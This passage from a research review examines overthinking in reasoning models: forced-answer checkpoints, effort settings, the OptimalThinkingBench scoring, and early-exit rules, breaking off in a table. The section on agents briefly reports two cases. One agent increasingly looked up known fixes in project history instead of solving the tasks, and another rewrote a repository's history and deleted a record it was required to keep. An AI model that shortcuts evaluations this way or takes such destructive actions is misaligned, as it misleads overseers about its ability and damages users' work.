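| ThinkLite-VL | VMCBench | 75.7 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| R1-VL | VMCBench | 70.1 | 71.1 | 79.9 |
| DualMind-VLM | MathVerse | 40.1 | 49.7 | 60.9 |
| R1-VL | MathVerse | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of questions on which the model was right at some point but wrong at the end, not what an ordinary stopping rule could gain. The first two columns come closer to measuring that gain, because they compare stopping at a fixed point, before any reasoning, with continuing to the end. In five of these six rows, continuing raised accuracy. On AI2D, VL-Rethinker's reasoning changed some right answers to wrong ones and slightly more wrong answers to right ones, for a net gain of 1.2 points, whereas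 the oracle counts every question the model got right at any point.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* reports a much smaller effect in mathematics. The researchers forced an answer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B every 512 tokens on MATH-500 problems. They took the first point in each chain where the forced answer was correct, if it came within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the chain ended. This gave 379 points, and the model continued from each one four times. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2), from 100% to 96.4%.

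Losses of the right answer were concentrated in a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Twelve of the points came from chains that had originally ended wrong, and new continuations from those points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the other points. In a larger set of eight new chains for each of 367 problems, ten problems produced 40% of all the losses. So the model usually keeps a correct answer, but on certain problems it is likely to abandon it repeatedly.

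The same study calculated how much accuracy an oracle could gain by stopping each chain at its best checkpoint. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each gain amounts to just two chains, out of 110 and 80 respectively. The larger set of 2,936 chains is more informative. In 100 of them (3.4%), the model had a right answer by 2,048 tokens but finished with a wrong one.

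### Why the two estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers a four-option question by guessing at random, then twice replaces its answer with a new random guess. Its final answer is right 25% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the three guesses is right is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, so the oracle gains 33 points. The model hasn't reasoned its way out of a correct answer, and stopping it at any point fixed in advance would not improve its accuracy.

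Luck may also explain why Ballon and colleagues' models started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one on 7 to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions. Each question has four options, and the models' final answers were wrong on 27 to 51% of the questions. If the models had first guessed at random, they would have started with the right answer on a quarter of the questions they ended up getting wrong, or 7 to 13% of all questions.

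Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation. Lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, but they found harmful overthinking on only 11% of those, compared with 24% of questions with free-form answers. This is good evidence that luck doesn't fully explain the harm. But the two groups contain different questions, and a model can lose more right answers on harder questions because its answers to them are less stable. A fairer test would ask the same questions in both formats.

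The number of flips found also depends on how often the researchers force an answer. Checking after every line, rather than every 512 tokens, will catch many more of the brief flips that Datta and colleagues treated as noise. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* compared different intervals on 240 chains. It found five chains that lost a correct answer when the checks were 1,024 or 512 tokens apart, and seven when they were 256 apart.

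The tasks and models also differ in ways that probably make real losses more common with pictures. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 chains that had lost a correct answer and found that most went wrong through faulty logic or by reinterpreting the picture, and few through miscalculation. A model can check a calculation it has written down, but nothing in the text stops it from misreading a diagram on a second look. Caldarella and colleagues also found harmful overthinking in two models on text-only mathematics and science questions, so pictures can't be the only cause.

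The estimates from mathematics may not hold for longer chains or larger models. Most of the experiments capped chains at 4,096 tokens, and longer chains give a model more time to lose a correct answer. When the researchers raised the cap to 16,384 tokens, 3.3% of chains lost a correct answer, compared with 2.5% when they cut the same chains at 4,096. All the models they tested have at most eight billion parameters.

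### Why accuracy can fall while every chain improves

Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens used so far, and accuracy often falls at high token counts. If the plot includes only chains that are still running, the drop may be the selection effect described earlier, since easy problems finish first.

In a hypothetical example, ten chains are still running at 2,000 tokens. Six are on easy problems and have the right answer. Four are on hard problems, and one of those has the right answer, so accuracy is 70%. By 3,000 tokens, the six easy chains have finished. The four hard ones are still running, and two of them now have the right answer. Accuracy among the running chains has fallen from 70% to 50%, although no chain has lost a right answer and one has gained one.

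To separate the two effects, one needs a number that the plot leaves out: how accurate the four surviving chains were at 2,000 tokens, which is 25%. The change then splits into two parts:

change in the curve = (50% − 25%) + (25% − 70%) = 25 − 45 = −20 points

The first bracket compares the same four chains at two times, so it measures the effect of the extra reasoning on them. The second compares two groups of chains at a single time, so it measures only the effect of which chains finished. Since the 25% cancels out, the split is exact for any set of chains.

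*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* applied this to several small models. The table shows changes in percentage points, summed over 512-token steps from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, except in the last row, which covers 4,096 to 16,384. The problems are from MATH-500, except in the row for OlympiadBench, a harder set.

| Model | Change in the curve | Same chains over time | Which chains remain |
|---|---|---|---|
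| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, longer chains | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The chains that kept running improved in every row. Where the curve fell, the chains that had stopped caused the drop. The last row is the least certain, because the 95% interval for the chains that kept running is −4.4 to +21.8, which includes a small loss.

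The improvement is net of any losses, so it is consistent with the finding that some chains lose correct answers. It also doesn't establish that the gain justified the extra tokens. But it undermines a common argument for making models stop sooner, which treats a falling curve as evidence that they think too long.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, avoided the problem by counting every chain. They kept the final answers of chains that had finished and forced answers from the rest. On a 500-question sample of MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. More thinking kept helping, but each additional point of accuracy took more tokens.

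### Turning the effort up

Many commercial models have an effort setting that roughly controls how much they think. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared settings across several model families and lists seven cases in which a model moved to a higher setting. Accuracy rose in five cases, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. It fell by 1.7 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, from the high to the maximum setting, and by 0.5 points for GPT-5.2 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, from medium to extra high.

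These drops are too small to show that maximum effort does harm. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.7 points is about three questions, and the comparison uses only averages for the whole benchmark. Some of the gains are also too small to be conclusive. GPT-5.2 gained 2.3 points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so it solved less than one more problem per attempt.

The accuracy gained relative to tokens used declines more clearly as effort increases. Wani and colleagues divide the accuracy that reasoning adds, in percentage points, by how many times more tokens it uses. For GPT-5.2, this score falls from 8.0 at medium effort to 3.8 at extra high on AIME 2025, and from 1.3 to 0.3 on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that the kind of task matters more than its difficulty. Reasoning adds the most accuracy for the tokens it uses when each step depends on the one before, as in mathematics and programming,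 and the least when the model mainly has to recall a fact. This fits the results on early commitment, in which models often had their final answers to recall questions before they wrote anything.

### The same question at two settings

We can't tell by comparing finished answers whether a low effort setting makes a model reason more efficiently or just stop sooner. Carlon and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by running gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same questions at different settings. They cut off the high-effort run at the number of tokens the low- or medium-effort run had used, then read an answer from both.

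The lower-effort setting was ahead in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. But the design favored it, because its run ended where the model chose to stop, while the high-effort run usually broke off partway through. To correct for this, Carlon and colleagues also cut both runs at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which run had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished accounted for most of its lead. When both were still running, neither setting was clearly ahead.

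So the lower setting mostly made these models finish sooner, without clearly improving their reasoning up to a given point. Finishing sooner helps under a tight deadline, but the models could reach higher accuracy on the high setting when the researchers let them finish.

Finishing their reasoning also made the models very sure of their answers, including the wrong ones. In 21 to 36% of the completed lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with at most 12% of the high-effort runs cut off at the same length. After a model finishes reasoning, its probabilities may therefore not show that another option is worth reconsidering.

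Carlon and colleagues also stated a token limit in Qwen3-14B's prompt, which shortened its chains by 12 to 17%. The size of the limit hardly mattered: raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the typical chain on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Asking the model to be concise and give a usable answer early worked better on MMLU-Pro, where it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Much of that gain came from finishing earlier, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs in which both runs were unfinished, so the instruction seems to have improved the order in which the model worked. At 2,048 tokens the benefit was no longer clear.

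In another experiment, the researchers took unfinished Qwen chains that had led to a wrong answer and either asked for an answer at once or let the model continue for a long time. The immediate answers were right in 20.0 to 30.1% of cases and the later ones in 26.5 to 38.2%. Between 36 and 56% of the continuations ended with the original wrong answer. More thinking therefore rescued some of these chains, but not many, and some of the remaining problems may have been too hard for the model.

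### Effort in agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, so its effort setting affects what it does as well as how long it thinks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested eight models on two sets of single questions and two sets of agent tasks. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it failed eight tasks that it had solved at high effort and solved five that it had failed.

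Chance could easily produce this. Each agent task ran only once per setting, and a model that solves a task 80% of the time at both settings will appear to lose it in 16% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.2) and gain it in another 16%. If the 13 changed tasks were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with four runs per task and found reversals at about the rate expected by chance. The lost tasks are therefore poor evidence that extra thinking does harm, but someone who pays for the highest setting may still see the model fail a task that it would have solved at a lower one.

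There is much better evidence that extra thinking can be wasteful. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. For such tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, and the number of calls to the model nearly doubled. Turning thinking off could also be wasteful, because an agent that thinks too little at each step may need many more steps. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls per task with thinking off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

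Higher effort also changed the agents' methods. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's history, which can contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that repair in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of longer thinking on such tests may come from more persistent searching for the answer.

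More checking could even break work that would otherwise have passed. In a task to remove secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest if the first attempt failed a check did at least as well as always using the highest. Some of that advantage comes from having two attempts, and the method requires a reliable way to check the first. When models had to pick an effort setting from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than a random choice. A description may not show how hard a task is, in which case a model could judge how much effort it needs only after starting work.

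## Benchmarks that penalise both too little and too much thinking

A benchmark that measures only accuracy can't show how well a model judges the amount of thinking a question needs, because a model that spends 30,000 tokens on every question isn't penalised for the waste. A benchmark that measures only length gives its best score to a model that guesses immediately. The underthinking score penalises dropped ideas, but it gives a perfect result to a model that never produces a good one. A two-sided benchmark mixes questions that need thought with questions that don't, and gives a high score only to models that handle both. OptimalThinkingBench, first released in August 2025, uses this design.

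### An easy half and a hard half

For the easy half, Aggarwal and colleagues had Llama-4-Maverick, a model without a thinking mode, write simple questions and answers in 72 subjects. The answers were numbers, multiple-choice options, short phrases or paragraphs. The same model then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept a question only if all eight answers matched the original answer. This left 1,327 questions, and they added 133 of the easiest problems from the MATH set.

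The filter removes most hard or vague questions, but the same model wrote, checked and graded the questions, so it can miss an ambiguity at every stage. One question is which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. A tested model reasoned at length about whether to answer the ozone layer or the stratosphere, and chose the stratosphere. The benchmark counts this as an error, and Aggarwal and colleagues present it as overthinking, but the answer is defensible because the stratosphere contains the ozone layer.

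The hard half of the benchmark draws on 100 kinds of computer-generated puzzle and four sets of competition mathematics problems. A task qualified only if the small Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on beat the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B with thinking off. The required lead is 10 percentage points in the main text but 30 in the appendix. Eleven kinds of puzzle qualified, including mazes and logic problems, and the benchmark contains 50 of each, along with 60 problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions.

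These rules partly determine the result. Models without thinking were almost bound to do well on the easy half and badly on the hard half, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions that way.

### Calculating the score

On the easy half, the benchmark counts the share of questions that a model answers correctly using fewer than t thinking tokens, and averages that share over every t from 0 to 1,000. For a single correct answer that took T tokens, this reduces to

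credit = 1 − T/1000, or 0 if T is 1,000 or more

A correct answer after 200 tokens therefore earns 0.8, and a wrong answer earns nothing. On the hard half, the score is simply accuracy, with no charge for tokens. If E is the average credit on the easy half and H the accuracy on the hard half, both in per cent, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × E × H / (E + H)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't make up for failing one half by excelling at the other. The next table shows this for three invented models.

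| Invented model | Tokens per easy question | Easy accuracy (%) | Easy credit | Hard accuracy (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 0 | 95 | 95.0 | 15 | 25.9 |
| Always long | 800 | 95 | 19.0 | 60 | 28.9 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 95 | 85.5 | 55 | 66.9 |

The long model has the highest average accuracy, at 77.5% compared with 75% for the adaptive model, and the brief model uses the fewest tokens. But the adaptive model has a far higher combined score than either.

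### What real models scored

Aggarwal and colleagues tested 33 models, and OpenAI's o3 did best. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Thinking | Tokens per easy question | Easy credit | Hard accuracy (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | on | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | on | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
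| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | off | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | on | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |

Average length again hides how much length varied between questions. If Claude Sonnet 4 had used its average of 706 tokens on every easy question, its credit would have been about 29. Its actual credit was 71.3, so it answered most of them with far fewer tokens and a minority with far more.

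Most of the long chains probably came from mathematics. Qwen3-8B was right on 96.3% of the general questions and 98.1% of the whole easy half, so the 133 mathematics problems must carry about half the weight. With that weighting, it used about 2,300 tokens per mathematics problem and 854 per general question. Among the general questions, those with numerical answers took the most tokens, even when they only asked for a fact. The Qwen3 models also used an average of 42 more tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that models respond to such surface features instead of real difficulty. That explanation fits the numerical questions better than the extra options, since a model needs a few words to dismiss each added option anyway.

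All 33 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. A low score on the hard half could also mean either that a model stopped too soon or that it lacked the ability to solve the problems.

### Shorter thinking on the hard half

Developers usually test methods for reducing overthinking on accuracy and token savings in mathematics. Aggarwal and colleagues ran five of them through both halves.

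| Model and method | Tokens per easy question | Hard accuracy (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,172 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| with VeriThinker | 689 | 19.4 | 27.4 |
| with SB-DS | 110 | 14.5 | 24.3 |
| with L1 | 1,037 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
| with AdaptThink | 211 | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 47.7 | 24.3 |
| with model merging | 1,024 | 46.5 | 38.2 |
| with L1 | 867 | 34.6 | 28.5 |

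Accuracy on hard questions fell in five of the six combinations. The exception was AdaptThink, which adds a length term to the training reward. It cut tokens by 82% across all easy questions, but by only 37% on those outside mathematics.

The combined score can rise while a model gets worse at the problems that need thought, so its two halves are worth reading separately. L1, which also rewards the model for controlling its length, lowered Qwen3-8B's hard accuracy by 13.1 points and raised its easy credit by only 7.9. The combined score still rose by 4.2, because the harmonic mean depends most on the lower number, which was the easy credit.

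Choosing a mode for each question did less harm. A router, a separate model that turned thinking on only for questions it classified as complex, raised the average score of the Qwen3 models from 24.3 to 46.9. With perfect knowledge of which half each question came from, the score would have been 61.2. Telling the models not to overthink cut tokens on easy questions by 23% without lowering accuracy on them, but it lowered the score on the hard half by 1.1 points.

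### Too long compared with what?

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared 53 models on 14 kinds of basic arithmetic, such as adding or sorting lists of numbers. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was right 78.9% of the time and used 379 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to think at length, was right 72.2% of the time and used 6,066. They say a model overthinks if a more concise model is at least as accurate. This comparison shows which of the two models to use for arithmetic, but not whether Phi-4-reasoning would do better if it stopped sooner.

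The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and token efficiency, where efficiency runs from 1 for the lowest token count in the pool of tested models to 0 for the highest. A model's score can therefore change when someone adds another model to the pool. If token counts range from 100 to 6,000, a model that uses 3,000 has an efficiency of 0.51. Adding a model that uses 12,000 raises the first model's efficiency to 0.76.

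When Srivastava and colleagues capped output at 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell to 53.5%. The model averaged 1,013.5 tokens under the cap, so nearly every response must have reached it, and the drop mostly reflects reasoning that was cut off. Srivastava and colleagues instead attribute such drops to a lack of adaptive stopping. They also found that o3 was right 97% of the time at every effort setting and used about 8% more tokens at higher settings, and they concluded that such models can't adjust their thinking to the problem. But an adaptive model would show much the same result, since it would think little about simple sums at any setting and have almost no errors to correct.

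A fairer comparison uses the same model with thinking on and off. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, found that thinking took five to twenty times as long on simple questions and seldom helped models above 4 to 8 billion parameters. They also made date calculations harder in five steps. These are the results for Qwen3-235B-A22B:

| Level | Accuracy, thinking off (%) | Accuracy, thinking on (%) | Words, off | Words, on |
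|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.9 | 99.4 | 71 | 261 |
| 2 | 95.5 | 97.6 | 114 | 680 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 52.5 | 309 | 2,486 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 335 | 2,844 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 324 | 3,336 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only in a narrow middle range of difficulty and is wasted on tasks beyond a model's ability. The table supports at most the first claim. Thinking added about 2 to 4 points on the two easiest levels and 20, 33 and 37 points on the three harder ones, so the benefit was still growing at the hardest level they tested.

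Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each chain into "sub-thoughts", stretches of reasoning that each reach an answer, and labelled how each relates to the one before, for example as a check or a correction. In chains with at least three different answers, Qwen3-235B-A22B moved among them and could reach the right one at any stage, while Qwen3-32B and two other models usually approached the right answer step by step, then kept confirming it.

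Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as continuing after the accuracy gained from another sub-thought drops below a chosen threshold. On the level 3 date problems, both Qwen models reached that point after eight sub-thoughts. Stopping there instead of at the end of the chain would have raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy from 52.9% to 63.3%, but Qwen3-32B's by less than one percentage point. The larger gain is better evidence of harmful overthinking than an oracle gives, because one stopping point applies to every chain and lucky guesses can't inflate the gain in the same way. However, the researchers chose the stopping point after seeing the results.

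### Thinking time in models and people

Human response times measure difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on any model. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on problems that took people longer. Vankov and colleagues objected that chain length may only reflect a learned habit of writing at length, since GPT-OSS-120B wrote long chains even for 2 + 2.

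In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (May 2026), Hu and Wang tested whether the match between model token counts and human response times depends on the effort setting. They gave GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B six tasks, from arithmetic to judgements about everyday causes, at low, medium and high effort. They then correlated the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of human response time. Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Across the six task averages, the correlation was about 0.89 at every setting.

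The arithmetic results are the best evidence that models write more when a problem is harder. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, such as adding two numbers or three. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, which would not happen if they wrote at length regardless of difficulty.

The evidence on effort is much weaker because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and on arithmetic, chains were about equally long at low and high effort. Hu and Wang acknowledge that a stable correlation means little if the setting doesn't affect length. Their statistical test favoured "no difference" by only about 2.4 to 1, which is inconclusive. They suggest that the setting puts an upper limit on thinking and that training determines how much of that limit a model uses. That could explain why Carlon and colleagues, who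 used the same models on harder questions, found that high-effort runs lasted longer.

Newer models respond more strongly to the effort setting, at least when they operate computers. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, ten models used 1.8 to 9.1 times as many reasoning tokens per call at high effort as at low. Claude Opus 5 wrote no reasoning in 95% of calls at low effort and 76% at high. These figures don't include human response times, so they can't show whether effort changes how closely models match people.

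A high correlation can't show that a model thinks for the right length of time. If a model wrote ten times as much on every problem, each logarithm would rise by the same amount and the correlation wouldn't change. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, found that token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty, averaged over all the models and settings tested. This result has the same limitation, and the average could also hide models that think less on the hardest problems, as some did on HorizonMath.

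### What a test of calibration needs

Here, a model is well calibrated if it keeps thinking when further thought is worth the extra computation and stops when it isn't. A test of this has to measure difficulty separately for each model, since one model may recall an answer that another has to work out. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by having each model try every question alone with up to 40,960 tokens, and recording whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used.

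They then gave the models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with a single token budget per exam. Each problem showed its point value, so the test also included stakes. The seven models, among them previews of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, mostly worked through the problems in the order given. When values varied at random from 1 to 15 points, the correlation between a problem's value and the tokens spent on it was between 0.00 and 0.11. In the ten-problem exams with random values, the models worked on the problems offering the most points per token no more often than expected by chance. About a third of the tokens went to problems the same model had failed when it tried them individually.

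This ordering lowered every model's score on 20-problem exams, by an average of 5 points compared with giving each problem an equal share of the budget. Telling the models to plan made them attempt more problems but didn't make them favour valuable ones. Part of the failure may come from difficulty keeping track of a budget across a long text, which a model answering a single important question doesn't have to do.

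A test also needs several reasoning chains per question, because a single chain would be a poor guide to how much a model overthinks. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated 16 chains per question from each of six models, cut each chain about every 256 tokens, and forced 16 answers at each cut. It defined the ideal stopping point as the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after that point, and accuracy was 9.0 points lower at the end of the chain than there. Two chains from the same model on the same question typically differed by 20 points in the share of tokens after the ideal point.

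The 9-point loss is probably an overestimate, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at all of 32 cuts. With 16 answers at each cut, the highest measured accuracy will be about 75%, and the model will seem to lose 25 points by continuing. The measured loss was smallest on MATH-500, at 1.8 points, where nearly all answers are right and accuracy therefore varies less by chance. It was largest on GPQA Diamond, at 17.0 points. Using half the answers to find the best cut and the other half to measure accuracy at that cut would remove this bias.

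A test should score the decision to stop as well as average length. If easy and hard questions are equally common, a model that uses 200 tokens on each easy question and 3,800 on each hard one has the same average as a model that uses 2,000 on every question. To address this, Guan and colleagues compare each stopping method with the best result that any method of its type could have achieved on the same reasoning chains. Their comparison accounts for accuracy and token use, but not for how much a wrong answer would matter.

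Regret is the difference in expected value between the best available choice and the one the model made. It can account for the accuracy gained by continuing, the cost of an error and the cost of more thinking. *Late but Valuable* (2026) uses regret to score decisions in problems where the best choice can be calculated exactly, with experiments on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. For ordinary questions, researchers would have to use repeated runs to estimate how accurate the model would be if it stopped and if it continued. Suppose an error costs 10 dollars and finishing the chain costs 5 cents. If continuing would raise accuracy by 4 points, it is worth 40 cents, and a model that stops has a regret of 35 cents. If the gain would be only 0.1 points, continuing is worth 1 cent, and a model that continues has a regret of 4 cents.

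## Tests of rules that stop or prolong reasoning from outside

The program that runs a model can override when the model stops reasoning. It can insert the marker that ends the chain of thought, or delete that marker so the model continues. Neither requires retraining, so researchers have tried dozens of rules for when to intervene. Most are early-exit rules, which are meant to save tokens by ending the reasoning once the answer seems settled.

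### How early-exit rules work

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules with one general procedure. At each checkpoint, such as the end of a sentence or every 512th token, the program measures something about the unfinished chain. If the measurement passes a test, the program inserts the end marker and the model writes its answer. Otherwise the model continues to the next checkpoint, and if no measurement passes, the chain runs to its natural end.

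A fixed token limit is the simplest case. The program measures only length, and stops every chain at, say, 2,000 tokens.

An agreement rule, such as DynaSoR, makes the model answer at each checkpoint and stops the reasoning when several answers in a row match. If the answers at 512, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens are 12, 18 and 18, a rule that requires two matching answers stops at 1,536 tokens and returns 18. These extra answers use tokens, and the matching answers may both be wrong. DEER instead has the model write a trial answer whenever it reaches a word such as "Wait", and stops if the model gives that answer a high enough probability.

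A probe rule stops the chain when a probe's confidence passes a threshold. It needs no trial answers, but someone has to train a probe for each model.

### The reported savings

Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when a model had passed its commitment boundary, the sentence at which confidence in the final answer jumps. They report that stopping there shortens reasoning chains by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. That figure is the highest median reduction across their models and test sets, and it includes only chains that had a boundary.

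Their accuracy results on MATH-500 are less favourable. Stopping at the first sentence that the probe classified as final saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full chains' accuracy. The full chains were right about 80% of the time, so this is a loss of roughly nine percentage points. Waiting for five such sentences in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy, a loss of less than two points. On logic puzzles, which the probe had not seen in training, the rule saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

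Boppana and colleagues report larger savings of 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, a 95% confidence threshold saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97% of accuracy. In these tests the program returned the option that the probe scored highest, without asking the model to answer, which only works when the possible answers are known in advance.

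### Replaying rules on stored chains

Researchers can compare rules fairly by storing one full chain per question, with forced answers at regular checkpoints, and working out where each rule would have stopped it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* did this on MATH-500 with 110 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 80 from the 7-billion-parameter version, none of which had been used to set the rules' thresholds. Each forced answer counted as 48 extra tokens. The oracle in the table stops each chain at the first checkpoint where the forced answer is correct, or lets it run to the end if there is none.

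| Rule | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 77.3 | 2,808 | 77.5 | 3,015 |
| Oracle | 79.1 | 1,713 | 80.0 | 1,836 |
| Two matching answers | 65.5 | 1,625 | 61.3 | 1,535 |
| Vote among checkpoints | 71.8 | 3,087 | 65.0 | 3,315 |

The researchers tried 44 configurations on the smaller model, and none raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. Those that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points. Voting among checkpoints lowered accuracy and also increased token use, because the trial answers used more tokens than stopping saved. The only clear gains in accuracy came from methods that generate several chains per question, and these used three to five times as many tokens.

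Besides its small gains in accuracy, the oracle saved 39% of the tokens. On the smaller model, 23 of the 110 chains had no correct checkpoint, so the oracle let them run on. If they all reached the cap of 4,096 tokens, they account for half of the tokens the oracle used. A rule that could also recognise such chains and stop them immediately would save far more.

The replay is a harsh test for some of the rules. Its checkpoints were 512 tokens apart, about ten times the length of a reasoning step, so two published rules never fired at their original settings, which the researchers had to rescale. They couldn't replay rules like DEER because they hadn't stored the token probabilities these rules need. They say the result doesn't rule out a beneficial early exit.

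Nguyen and colleagues partly fill this gap by testing ten rules on five models and eight benchmarks, including benchmarks for programming and for whether a model repeats falsehoods. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the models. Statistical early exit and EntroCut both monitor the model's uncertainty as it writes.

| Rule | gpt-oss-20b, maths and science | gpt-oss-20b, code | gpt-oss-20b, factuality | Qwen3.5-4B, maths and science | Qwen3.5-4B, code | Qwen3.5-4B, factuality |
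|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 89.4 | 62.4 | 70.3 | 86.5 | 51.8 | 68.3 |
| Full chain | 82.4 | 51.0 | 61.1 | 80.2 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Statistical early exit | 82.4 | 51.4 | 60.9 | 80.2 | 42.6 | 57.3 |
| DEER | 77.3 | 52.8 | 59.4 | 68.6 | 37.0 | 46.5 |
| EntroCut | 77.3 | 47.8 | 59.5 | 70.0 | 32.3 | 45.9 |
| No thinking | 38.1 | 38.5 | 53.6 | 46.9 | 25.4 | 52.4 |

Statistical early exit kept its accuracy largely because it seldom shortened the reasoning by much. On code, DEER did well with gpt-oss-20b but badly with Qwen3.5-4B. On the factuality questions, stopping partway under seven of the ten rules left Qwen3.5-4B less accurate than not thinking at all.

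The oracle gains here are 6 to 11 points, well above those in the replay. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference, since this oracle takes the best of 12 token limits and the factuality questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice. In programming, each limit also gives the model a new attempt, and the oracle counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes the tests.

### Reasoning that resumes after the end marker

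Inserting the end marker doesn't always end the reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied DEER and DynaSoR to four models and found that a model sometimes kept reasoning in the part of the output meant for the answer, then wrote a second end marker. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's token counts, which cover the chain and the answer.

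| Model | Rule | Second marker (%) | Accuracy, full chain (%) | Accuracy, early exit (%) | Saving in chain (%) | Saving in total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DEER | 2.2 | 51.7 | 42.5 | 26 | 19 |
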